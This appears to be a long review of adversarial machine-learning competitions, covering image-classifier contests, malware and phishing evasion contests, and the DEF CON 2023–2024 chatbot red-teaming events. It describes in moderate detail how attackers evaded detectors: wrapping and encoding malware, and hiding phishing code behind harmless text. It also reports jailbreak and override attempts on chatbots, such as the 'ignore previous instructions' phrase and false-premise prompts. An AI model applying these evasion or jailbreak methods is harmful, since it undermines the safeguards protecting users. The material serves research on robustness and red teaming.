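Here xᵢ stands for the features at position *i*, *w* gives more weight to positions with similar features, and C scales the result. The block then adds the average back to the original features to preserve useful detail. Unlike the 2017 denoiser, these blocks were adversarially trained with the rest of the network.

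Adversarial training probably explains most of the winners' success. In their test against the five 2017 attacks, a ResNet-152 network without denoising blocks scored 43.1% under the strict rule. Adding four blocks raised this to 46.4%, and adding one after every unit raised it to 49.5%. Training the version without blocks took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs, and Sharma and colleagues had ruled out adversarial training on ImageNet because it required too much computation. The ranking may therefore partly reflect which teams had enough computing power for adversarial training.

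GeekPwn also held a live contest on stage. Two members of the winning defense team, Cihang Xie and Yuxin Wu, won it by making Amazon's celebrity recognition service identify the event's host as Arnold Schwarzenegger.

### Product photographs at IJCAI-19

Alibaba ran the next contest with IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, and used the same three tracks. In its plan, Alibaba (2019) promised 110,000 product photographs in 110 categories and described the contest as the first of its kind to use pictures from online shops. Attackers in 2017 had guessed which public networks the defenses contained, and the new categories would probably have made this harder. IJCAI (2019) scheduled a four-hour session for the challenge on August 15. Alibaba does not seem to have published a paper on the results.

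### Attacking thirty defenses on a fixed budget

In 2021, Tsinghua's TSAIL group and Alibaba's security group organized two contests on Tianchi, Alibaba's competition platform, as part of the AI Security Challengers Program series. Both accepted only attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the white-box contest, which ran on ARES, Tsinghua's software for testing robustness.

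In the first stage, entrants attacked 15 defenses they knew, including TRADES and the method of Mądry and colleagues. The best 100 teams went on to a second stage with 15 secret defenses. Their programs could still compute gradients on these models, but the teams could not tune the programs to the models. The best 20 teams reached the final, which used the same secret models and ten times as many images. In each stage, 13 of the models classified CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8 out of 255, and two classified ImageNet images, with a budget of 4 out of 255.

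An attack's score was its average error rate over all models and images:

Score(A) = (1/|M|) Σᵢ (1/|D|) Σⱼ 1[Mᵢ(A(xⱼ)) ≠ yⱼ]

Here M is the set of models and D the set of images. A(xⱼ) is the attacked version of image xⱼ, yⱼ is its correct label, and the bracket equals 1 if model Mᵢ misclassifies A(xⱼ) and 0 otherwise. The published scores are percentages and include images that a model would have misclassified without an attack, so an ineffective program would still have scored above zero.

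An attack program could compute an average of at most 100 gradients and 200 predictions per image, and the whole run could take no more than three hours on one GPU. The organizers used only adversarially trained models, partly because these were the best defenses available and partly because their gradients were easy to compute. They also asked for general attacks and let programs use only the models' logits. The contest therefore measured how efficiently an attack could search for adversarial examples more than whether it could get around an unfamiliar defense.

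According to the third-place team, about half of the images were easy to attack, about 40% were almost impossible, and the remaining 10% decided the ranking. Suppose there are 1,000 images, so the program can compute 100,000 gradients in total. If it treats every image alike, it can compute only 100 for each. If it first uses ten gradients per image to sort the images into these groups, it has 90,000 left for the 100 images that decide the ranking, or 900 each.

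The leading teams differed mostly in how they chose which images to keep attacking. The third-placed team first attacked with a larger budget, such as twice the permitted one, and gave up on any image the model still classified correctly. It estimated that this wrongly discarded about one image in 10,000. The winners, from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, abandoned images whose loss stayed low and gave the others more steps at each restart. Abandoned images count as correctly classified, so the measured accuracy is still an upper bound.

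The winners also chose better starting points. Ordinary PGD starts from random pixel changes. A 2020 method called output diversified initialization (ODI) picks a random number for each label and changes the image to raise or lower the labels' scores accordingly, so each restart begins with different model outputs. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the starts that led to successful attacks were unevenly spread, in a pattern specific to each defense. Their program records the pattern from the first restart and favors it in later ones. On some models, the successful starts tended to raise the score of the correct label, which the researchers suspected was a sign of gradient masking.

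The winning team scored 51.104, and the sixth-placed team scored 50.887. The fourth-placed team published how much each technique added to its first-stage score.

| Attack | First-stage score |
|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 |
| PGD with ODI | 51.76 |
| As above, with a new target label at each restart | 52.09 |
| As above, with momentum | 52.23 |
| As above, with starts based on real pictures instead of random numbers | 52.40 |

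ODI, which anyone could have downloaded before the contest, accounts for 5.58 of the 6.22 points gained over PGD. The winners scored 52.53 in the same stage, only 0.77 above PGD with ODI. The contest's main benefit was speed. In later tests on nearly 50 defenses, Liu and colleagues always found a lower robust accuracy than existing methods, with about a tenth as many steps on average, so checking a new defense properly now takes less computation. Dong and colleagues also added the top five attacks to a public benchmark, where developers can upload new defenses.

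### Scoring attacks by how the pictures look

The other 2021 contest set no limit on how much an attacker could change an ImageNet photograph, so the organizers used software to score the results in the first two stages and people to score them in the final (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*). Attackers had no access to the target models, so they relied on attacks transferring from other models. The organizers switched to larger target models for the second stage.

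The software combined the attack's success rate with two measures of image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the altered pictures as a group with the originals, and a high value suggests that they look unnatural. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different each altered picture looks from its own original. The score was

100 × success rate × √(1 − FID/200) × √(1 − 2 · (LPIPS − 0.2))

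with FID capped at 200 and LPIPS kept between 0.2 and 0.7. For example, an attack with a success rate of 90%, an FID of 20 and an LPIPS of 0.25 would score 81. Without the LPIPS term, entrants could have submitted unrelated pictures from the internet that were already known to fool classifiers.

For the final, the organizers ran the remaining teams' programs on 5,000 private images. Five people compared each successful adversarial example with its original. If a majority thought the meaning had changed, the image scored zero. Otherwise, it earned its average quality rating divided by 5, so a perfect attack would have scored 5,000. The paper lists level 1 as the best quality, but the formula rewards high numbers, so the organizers presumably reversed the scale. The bird-or-bicycle proposal had required the judges to be unanimous.

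| Team | Software score, stage 1 | Software score, stage 2 | Human score, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 81.98 | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 42.40 | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 84.69 | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 87.80 | 66.27 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 71.17 | 56.37 | 1,805 |

Human judgment changed the ranking. Advers had the highest software score of these teams in the first stage, but came fourth in the final, even though it fooled the models on 95.48% of the images. Its final score implies that its successful images had an average quality of about 1.9 out of 5, counting those with a changed meaning as zero. The winners reported an average of 2.85, which implies that they fooled the models on only about 78% of the images.

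Advers had allowed changes of up to 32 out of 255 on every picture. AdvRandom looked for the smallest change likely to work. It built each adversarial example on one group of eight models and tested it on a second group, trying limits from 4 to 64 until the second group gave the correct label a probability below 1%. To help the attack transfer, it used TSAIL's momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, all from earlier work.

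The contest was less unrestricted than its name suggests. At least three of the top five teams, including the winner, capped the change to each pixel, as in 2017. Advers tried other kinds of attack and chose this one because it got a higher software score. The third-placed team included LPIPS, one of the organizers' measures, in its attack's loss. A score that penalizes distance from the original favors small changes even if the rules allow any change, so teams had little reason to try the new photographs or 3D scenes that the bird-or-bicycle organizers had wanted.

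The contests also had fewer serious entrants than their team counts suggest. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), the winners' later paper, reports that they placed first among 1,559 teams, but Chen and colleagues counted submissions from only about 100 teams. Liu and colleagues reported 1,681 teams in the white-box contest, where the organizers received just over 2,500 submissions and about 100 attacks they considered high-quality. The 2017 competition had 91 entries in its non-targeted track, so the number of serious entrants seems to have grown little.

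### Did the 2018 winner's defense last?

It lasted better than the 2017 winner's, but only against some attacks. The developers had tested a ResNet-152 version with white-box attacks of up to 2,000 steps and a budget of 16, and it still labeled 42.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Each of those attacks aimed at a specific wrong label, chosen at random from 1,000 categories. Most attackers would be satisfied with any mistake, which is much easier to cause because a classifier can confuse similar categories, such as two breeds of dog. When Qin and colleagues allowed any wrong label, the published network's accuracy fell to 7.5% on 1,000 images.

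The denoising blocks made little difference in that test, since the same kind of network without them scored 6.3%. With a budget of 4, the versions that Qin and colleagues trained themselves scored 38.9% with the blocks and 39.7% without them. Qin and colleagues also questioned whether 16 was a fair budget, because the altered pictures seemed to contain parts of objects from other categories.

Targeted attacks improved more slowly. *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020) tested the winners' released models, including one with the same ResNeXt-101 architecture as the contest entry. On that model, with 100 steps and a budget of 16, PGD produced the chosen label 31.56% of the time and the paper's own attack 36.36%. With ten steps, the rates were 5.00% and 17.54%. The 2021 white-box contest's secret models included a ResNet-152 from the feature-denoising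 paper, but Dong and colleagues published only scores averaged over all the models, so the contest does not provide another test.

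## What happens when the adversarial input must be working malware?

Attackers usually win, often with simple changes, but many of their altered files stop working. In the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), contestants altered real Windows malware to make detectors classify it as harmless. In 2019 and again in 2020, at least one entrant fooled every detector with all 50 files, but nobody managed this against the six defenses of 2021. The organizers struggled to check whether altered malware still worked, and in 2020 a fault in their test briefly put the wrong person in first place.

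### Behavior instead of a budget

MLSEC set no perturbation budget because malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small. The closest equivalent was a file size limit of 5 megabytes in 2019 and 2 megabytes in later years.

Programs are much more fragile than photographs, though, because a single altered byte can stop a program from starting. In *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning Competition*, a 2021 talk on their three years in the contest, Ceschin and Botacin warned that many published methods for generating adversarial malware produce files that don't work.

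MLSEC's organizers ran every altered file in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does. The file had to leave the same traces as the original, such as the files it wrote or the servers it contacted. This rule is closer to what an attacker needs than a limit on pixel changes, but a sandbox records only what a program does on one kind of machine. Ceschin and Botacin, and a team from the security company Kaspersky, each had an altered file that worked on their own computers but failed in the contest's sandbox.

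### Three years of altered malware

Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame and Zoltan Balazs, who tested antivirus software at MRG Effitas, started the contest in August 2019 at the DEF CON hacker convention. They supplied 50 pieces of malware and three published static detectors, which examined files without running them. A contestant earned one point for each detector that a working file got past.

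One of them, LightGBM, used features such as the file's size, timestamp and readable text. The other two read the raw bytes, and one of these was constrained to count only evidence that a file is malicious. In theory, adding harmless material to a file should not make such a detector less likely to flag it. In Ceschin and Botacin's tests, random data mainly affected the unconstrained raw-byte detector, but adding more than 10,000 pieces of text from harmless programs significantly affected all three.

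According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, about 70 people registered and 11 got past at least one detector. William Fleshman was the first to reach the maximum of 150 points, on August 28, and another contestant did so a few hours later.

In 2020 the organizers added a track for defenders. A defense had to raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless files, miss fewer than 10% of malicious ones, and respond within five seconds. Only two entries qualified. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) described getting even two as lucky, because the organizers were asking for something that companies usually sell. A separate contest at KDD 2019, a data-mining conference, had already included attack and defense tracks. TU Delft's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge* reports that the university's defenses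 were the most robust in that contest.

Attackers in 2020 faced these two defenses and the organizers' LightGBM model. They knew the LightGBM model, but the other two were hidden from everyone except their makers. About 60 people registered, and five got past at least one detector. The detectors checked files 5,654 times in all.

| Year | Detectors | What attackers knew | Registrants | Best malware score |
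|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3, chosen by the organizers | Everything | About 70 | 150 of 150 |
| 2020 | 1 from the organizers, 2 from contestants | One detector | About 60 | 150 of 150 |
| 2021 | 6 from contestants | None, except their own | More than 120 | 196 of 300 |

Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil won the attack track in 2020 with 150 points. The next three entries scored 47, 44 and 1. The winners used 741 queries, or about 15 per file. In their talk they reported fewer than five per file, but that is the number per successful evasion.

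They won again in 2021, when the rules banned droppers, which are programs that contain the original malware, write it to disk and run it. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the top contestants got between 25 and 32 of the 50 files past all six defenses.

CUJO AI also reported that the best defenses were evaded less than 0.2% of the time in almost 90,000 submissions, which probably understates the evasion rate. The 90,000 seems to be a count of queries, since the ten contestants in Ceschin and Botacin's results table made 86,860, and the organizers apparently counted a file sent to six detectors as six queries. Each defense would then have seen about 15,000 files, and the winning defense's 162 evasions would be about 1.1%. One contestant made 55,701 of the queries, so the rate depends heavily on how often that person failed.

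The winning defense, also from Ceschin and Botacin, had a more serious problem. When Kaspersky's team gave the contest's detectors ordinary programs such as Notepad, Paint and parts of Windows, this defense labeled most of them malicious. A detector that flags almost any unfamiliar program is hard to evade but impractical for everyday use. The defense had passed the organizers' false-alarm test, but Kaspersky's team suspected that the test files came from EMBER, the same public collection that contestants had used for training.

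### The sandbox fault of 2020

On September 6, 2020, Ceschin and Botacin uploaded the last of their files and reached the maximum score. They led until the final hours, when Ryan Reeves overtook them. The organizers closed the contest on September 19 and concluded that Reeves had won, because the rules broke ties in favor of whoever had used fewer queries.

The rules also required winners to publish their methods. After reading Reeves's account, the organizer who ran the website realized that the system had accepted every file as working malware for the last five days of the contest, even files that crashed. The organizer had introduced the fault while fixing a smaller one. Without the invalid files, Reeves was no longer first, and the title went to Ceschin and Botacin, who had finished before the fault appeared.

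The first contest had similar problems. MRG Effitas reported that over three weeks and about sixty code changes, the system rejected valid files and accepted broken ones. Some contestants believed they had reached the maximum score and learned days later that they hadn't. Accepting broken files can reverse a ranking because a file that crashes is easy to make and may look harmless to a static detector.

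### PEberus, the winning defense of 2020

Erwin Quiring, Konrad Rieck and colleagues at the Technische Universität Braunschweig won the defense track with PEberus (PE is the file format of Windows programs). *Against All Odds* (2020) describes the system, which combined three kinds of protection.

The first dealt with the *semantic gap*, the difference between what a detector reads in a file and what Windows uses when it runs the program. Windows ignores some parts of a program file, so an attacker can fill them with harmless-looking material without affecting the malware. This can mislead a detector that counts those parts as evidence, but a defense can treat such material as suspicious. For a 2021 entry described in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, Mosquera borrowed three such checks from the Braunschweig team. The checks look for duplicated sections, extra data between sections, and extra data after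 the end of the program.

PEberus also used several different classifiers, since a change that hides malware from one may not hide it from another. But each classifier that can raise an alarm may also raise false ones, and the contest required a false alarm rate below 1%.

The third protection was a memory of earlier queries, which the NeurIPS 2018 contest had banned because it lets a defense recognize near-copies. Alejandro Mosquera's entry stored a fingerprint of each file its classifiers had caught and compared new files with these fingerprints. It computed the fingerprints only from parts of the program that are hard to change without breaking it, so adding material to a file did not affect them.

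Ceschin and Botacin's attacks give a rough measure of how much PEberus helped. They first added harmless text and random data to the 50 files. After this, 36 files evaded the organizers' model and eight evaded the pair's own defense, but none evaded PEberus. They then hid the malware inside another program, as they had in 2019, and every file evaded the organizers' model. To get past their own defense, they made the outer program resemble a harmless one. At that stage, 21 files had evaded PEberus. The pair guessed that PEberus was detecting the hidden malware, so they encoded it, and all 50 files got through.

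PEberus completely stopped the simplest kind of change, so attackers had to combine several others. It did not stop a skilled team for long, but to win it only had to be evaded less often than the other two.

Mosquera designed the 2021 entry to slow attackers down by forcing them to use more queries and sandbox runs, assuming that they would eventually get past any defense. It combined PEberus-style checks, a memory, several classifiers and a randomized group of neural networks. It came second of six defenses, with 193 evasions compared with 1,840 for the weakest.

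### Why simple changes beat optimization

The winners thought they did well because they hardly changed the malware itself. In a blog post on the first two contests, SECRET (2020), the Brazilian team's research group, explained that editing a program's internal structure is hard, while putting the whole program inside a new one leaves the original intact, so the malware should still work. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) added in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* that such changes are easy to explain. When one succeeds, the defender learns which weakness to fix, whereas it may be unclear why an automated generator's files worked.

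In 2021, Kaspersky's team trained its own neural network on EMBER and used gradients to find which feature values would make malware look harmless. It then added material to malware files to give them those values. The modified files evaded its own network and other kinds of model trained on the same data. But five of the six contest defenses still detected them, and the sixth was a poor detector that misclassified files after almost any change.

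The team suggested that the defenses may have ignored the features it had changed, or may have cut off the added material before classifying the file, as the organizers had recommended. In either case, success against the attacker's substitute model would no longer predict success against the target. Image attackers rarely have this problem, because an image classifier normally uses every pixel they can change.

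Kaspersky's team then copied characteristics of a harmless Windows file into the malware. This earned about 180 points before the sandbox check, enough for second place. But many of the files no longer behaved correctly, and the team finished sixth. The sixth-placed entry in the final table has 86 points, so the team apparently lost more than half its score in the sandbox check.

In these accounts, simple changes were enough, but the contests were not a fair test of optimization. In 2020 the winners already knew two of the three detectors, the organizers' and their own. In 2021 the top two attackers were also the top two defenders, and CUJO AI said this was no coincidence. The Brazilian team also had its own sandbox, so it could discard broken files before submitting. Mosquera, who combined optimization with manual changes, came second in the 2021 attack track with 167 points and 3,004 queries.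 The winners scored 196 points with 600 queries. Mosquera blamed many of the extra queries on the lack of a local sandbox.

The detectors' design also favored simple changes, because a static detector may miss what a hidden program does once it starts. Commercial products, which often combine several methods, were affected too. CUJO AI submitted ten of the 2020 files to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines. On average, 79% of the engines detected the originals and 62% detected the winners' versions, although nobody had designed those versions to evade these engines. An ordinary file-compression program reduced detection further, to 53%. VirusTotal is an imperfect guide to how complete products perform. MRG Effitas also found in 2019 that traditional antivirus signatures still caught most files that attackers had only padded.

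### Phishing pages and faces

In 2021 the organizers added a phishing track, partly because few people have experience with malware. Microsoft, the main sponsor, quoted Balazs as saying the track was meant to lower barriers to entry. Contestants altered ten fake web pages so that seven detectors would each give them a phishing probability below 0.1. Each altered page had to produce exactly the same screenshot as the original, which is much easier to check than a program's behavior.

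Four contestants achieved perfect scores, and most needed an average of five to eight queries per evasion. Kaspersky's team won after inferring from the speed of the replies that the detectors probably read a page's source code without displaying it. The team encoded the real page so that it appeared only in a browser, then surrounded the code with harmless text. As with the wrapped malware, the detectors read something different from what the victim would see.

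The organizers narrowed this gap in 2022. According to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), they trained some of the detectors on each page's structure after processing its code, which stopped the older attacks. Biagio Montaruli won that year's phishing track. The review doesn't mention a malware track.

In the other 2022 track, contestants changed photographs so that a face recognition system identified the person as somebody else, and were ranked by the system's confidence. Alexander Meinke won with 89.999912 out of a possible 90, mostly by blending part of the other person's face into the photograph. Jérôme Rony, a 2018 NeurIPS co-winner, built adversarial examples on a substitute model. Rony's pictures resembled the originals more closely than any other contestant's, but came fourth because their confidence score was 89.984533.

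### Android malware in 2025

The most recent malware contest, the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, reintroduced an attack budget. ELSA, a European research network on safe AI, held it at the SaTML security conference in April 2025. There is no sign of a 2026 edition.

In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the rules and their winning entry. The first track represented each app as a list of 1,461,078 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission or contains a certain network address. An attack program could change up to 25, 50 or 100 of them. It received the detector's score and repeatedly combined and varied the most successful sets of changes. It altered only the list, so a working app that matched might be impossible to build. The second track used real apps, and its attack program discarded any change that damaged the app or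 prevented it from being built.

The table shows the share of malware that four of the detectors caught. A detector qualified only if it raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless apps.

| Detector | No attack | 25 features changed | 100 features changed | Real apps, up to 100 features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% (unofficial) |
| SecSVM (baseline) | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
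| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN (baseline) | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

DeepTrust uses two adversarially trained neural networks in sequence. If the first classifies an app as malicious with high confidence, its score is final. Otherwise the second evaluates the app, and the decision sometimes returns to the first. An attacker therefore has to fool both networks but sees only one score at a time. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that this makes the search for a successful change unpredictable.

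Part of that advantage may come from misdirecting the attack program, much as gradient masking does. An attacker who knew the design and could run both networks might lower both scores together, which the contest's program did not do. However, the first network alone still caught 12.4% of the malware after 100 changes, more than twice SecSVM's rate, though it raised too many false alarms to qualify.

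The organizers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, had entrants run the supplied attack code on their own detectors and submit the results, so no outsider tried to break DeepTrust during the contest. This made the contest closer to RobustBench than to MLSEC, where participants kept changing their methods until something worked.

All four detectors did better on real apps than on lists with 100 changes, and DeepTrust lost almost nothing. The need to keep an app valid probably explains some of this, but the second attack also used less information about the detectors, and each attempt took much longer because the program had to build a new app. Stronger attacks on real apps exist, including one cited in *More Is Never Less* (2026) that transplants parts of harmless apps into malicious ones. In an earlier study, that attack produced an evasive version of every malware sample in all four configurations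 tested. The study did not test DeepTrust, so it doesn't show whether DeepTrust would keep its 77.7% against such an attack.

The third track tested how well detectors trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 worked on apps from 2020 to 2022, with no attack program. DREBIN, which had caught nothing after 100 changes, came first, with DeepTrust close behind. Robustness to the scripted attack gave no advantage on newer apps, at least in this contest. One might have expected it to help, since *REPLICANT* (2026) points out that malware changes over time partly because its authors are trying to avoid detection.

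## What did mass red teaming of chatbots at DEF CON measure?

The 2023 event mainly measured how often graders agreed with players who thought they had made a chatbot misbehave. Graders agreed 42% of the time, but that figure does not estimate how robust the chatbots were. The 2024 event asked participants to document flaws in one open model, and it mainly produced corrections to the developer's written claims.

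### How the companies came to take part

AI Village, which runs the machine-learning program at DEF CON, had hosted the announcement of the malware evasion contest every year. That contest required skill in both machine learning and reverse engineering, which kept most people out. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* explains that the organizers wanted something that more hackers could try.

A few AI companies were interested in the event until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users then began to publicize its failures, the companies felt under attack, and by the end of January 2023 the organizers had decided to cancel it. A trial with 30 community college students in March and support from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy revived the plan. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported that the White House's involvement was needed to convince the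 companies.

The White House also influenced the tasks, each of which the organizers linked to a principle in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, such as privacy. The companies required that players not know which model they were attacking and that the organizers wait six months before disclosing their findings. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like." The agreements were expected to rule out any comparison between companies.

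The organizers' transparency report came out in April 2024, almost eight months after the event. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the report's authors included people from Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models were tested, but described their analysis as independent.

### The tasks and the results

Over two and a half days in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each player had 50 minutes at a laptop with a randomly chosen model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. Players picked from a board of 21 tasks, talked to the model, and submitted the conversation when they believed they had succeeded. Human graders awarded points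 for the submissions they accepted, and each of the top three players won a graphics card worth $4,500.

In the table, the number of conversations per task comes from the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, and the acceptance rates come from the transparency report, as given in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*.

| What the player had to make the model do | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
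|---|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Grant administrator rights at a fictitious company | 1,378 | More than half |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
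| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Well-known tricks mostly failed. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions never worked in 580 tries. Questions that contained a false assumption worked much better, because the models tended to accept the assumption and build on it. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organizers, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that confirm what a user already believes. The example conversations support this conclusion, which doesn't depend on the exact success rates.

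### Why the acceptance rate is not a robustness estimate

Players held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them, and graders accepted 2,702. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported a success rate of 15.5%, which is the share of all conversations that were accepted. The share of submissions accepted was 42.3%. The organizers' slides list 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts. ITPro Today mistakenly reported 2,702 as the total number of submissions.

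Neither the share of conversations nor the share of submissions that graders accepted gives the chance that an attack succeeds. Many of the unsubmitted conversations may have been idle experiments, or may have ended when the 50 minutes ran out. The submissions leave out nearly all the attempts that players knew had failed. Suppose players hold 100 conversations on each of two tasks. They submit 50 on the first task, of which the graders accept 25, and four on the second, of which the graders accept three. The second task has the higher acceptance rate, 75% compared with 50%, although the model failed far more often on the first.

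A low rate may therefore mean that a model resisted, or only that players and graders disagreed about what counted as a failure. Graders can check a calculation, but they have to use interpretation to judge whether a model has excused a human rights violation. CyberScoop described a player who got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. The graders disagreed about whether this was a failure, though Chowdhury, one of the graders, thought it was. The organizers had already learned from a July rehearsal at Howard University that final grades needed more than one person, partly because a grader may lack the cultural background to judge a conversation.

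The rate also depends on who played and which tasks they chose. The credit card task drew twelve times as many conversations as the one on inconsistent treatment of groups. The three winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%, about twice the overall rate. Many others were beginners, but KQED reported that a cybersecurity student named Bowman, who had never used AI before, briefly led the scoreboard after extracting a card number with a simple trick.

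Six of the tasks, which accounted for 27% of the conversations, asked only for a wrong calculation or for false statements about places, politics, economics, law or citizens' rights. These tasks did not test a defense, because a user who gets a chatbot to add incorrectly has shown that it is unreliable but has not broken a safeguard. In the earlier contests on images and malware, by contrast, every successful attack made a classifier fail at the job its developers had built it to do.

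Finally, the overall figures average eight very different systems. According to OODA Loop's summary, some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with extra filters. Because the organizers assigned models at random, they could have compared the companies fairly, at least on tasks that enough people tried. That comparison would have been the most informative result, but the dataset does not label conversations by company, which preserves the anonymity that persuaded the companies to take part.

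AI Village reported an average of 10.29 turns per conversation and 8.68 for accepted submissions. A turn is probably a single message, either a question or a reply, since the slides give a similar average of 9.40 with messages counted that way. On 15 of the 20 tasks that AI Village compared, accepted conversations were shorter than rejected ones. A player whose attack works can stop and submit it, while a player whose attack fails is likely to keep trying, so this difference doesn't mean that short attacks work better. AI Village recommended limiting turns on easier tasks so that players would try a dozen different ideas instead of pursuing one for a dozen turns.

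### What the organizers wanted from it

The organizers wanted to let people test models legally, draw newcomers into AI security and produce a dataset that others could study. They did not present the event as a measurement of robustness. The event did well by those aims. It attracted more than 2,200 people, including 220 students from 18 states, and the organizers released what they called the largest semi-public collection of long conversations with several models. The companies also valued the large number of participants. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that a company can't do red teaming at scale internally.

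A stronger claim for public red teaming is that a large, varied crowd finds problems a company's own testers would miss. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that in-house teams are often not diverse enough and tend to favor the developer's own list of harms. The 2023 event is weak evidence for this. AI Village itself later wrote, in *Generative Red Team 3*, that the format "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws." One likely reason is that the board of tasks gave points only for kinds of failure the organizers had already thought of.

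### From one bad output to a documented flaw

AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* described the 2023 entries as single examples of a model behaving poorly, and asked for real evaluations in 2024. The 2024 target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests and answers. Players had to find a *flaw*, which the organizers defined as unexpected behavior outside the model's intended purpose and scope.

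Under that definition, the developer must first state the model's purpose and scope. The Allen Institute did so in a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Like the threat model in an image contest, the card gave players a claim they could refute. The institute deliberately made the claim ambitious, stating that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model.

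According to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by CSET's Colin Shea-Blymyer (2024), one claim about the model was that it would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single improper answer doesn't contradict this claim. If the model refuses exactly 95% of such questions, the chance of at least one improper answer in 20 questions is 64%. Five improper answers out of 20 would be much harder to reconcile with the claim, since the chance of five or more is about 0.3%.

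Even this calculation assumes that the 20 questions are typical of those the card covers. A player could ask 400 questions, collect the 20 or so improper answers that a 95% refusal rate allows, and report only those. The organizers guarded against this by recording every prompt and answer. Unusual questions can still mislead, so a good report also has to describe a recognizable class of requests on which the model does worse than promised.

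### What the 2024 players found

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports in two days and received $7,400 of the $10,000 available. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts the total at $7,850, shared by 48 people. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, and played the part of a company deciding whether to act on a report. The Allen Institute was therefore judging complaints about its own model, although volunteers helped participants argue their cases.

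The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the player had shown one example of a known type of failure instead of a systematic problem. Many of these examples were jailbreaks, inputs that make a language model give output it was trained to refuse. To keep players interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstrated flaw. Players could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day.

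One security engineer's early reports were all single jailbreaks. The engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected them, then benefited from the $50 payments, and was frustrated again when single jailbreaks no longer qualified. After several discussions with the judges, the engineer documented broader failures. The engineer won $2,350, almost a third of the money paid out, including two $500 payments and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. Another participant, Farley, drew a similar lesson from the first day in *GRT2 Review*, which was to collect more data and use simple math to challenge the card's statistics.

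Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for the best single submission, also began with a jailbreak and at first did not understand how a flaw differed from a vulnerability. After talking with an organizer, Shea-Blymyer understood that the target was the model card. The card did not cover legal advice, so Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo for help with laws that did not exist, and it readily described them. The first report contained eight prompts with statistics on how often each succeeded. The judges asked for 20, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more.

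The finding covered a whole class of uses, and the Allen Institute changed the model card to warn that the model might give professional advice but could not replace a qualified person. McGregor and colleagues wrote that this made responsible users much less likely to repeat incidents in which lawyers had cited invented cases in court filings, though that depends on users reading the card. The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which the players had not seen, so their report exposed a gap in the documentation as well as a fault in the model.

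When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it was supposed to produce a refusal. In the version used at DEF CON, it only prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. Nobody had told the players, and the judges discovered the difference while reading reports. Some of the successful jailbreaks therefore reflect how the organizers connected the two models more than they reflect either model alone.

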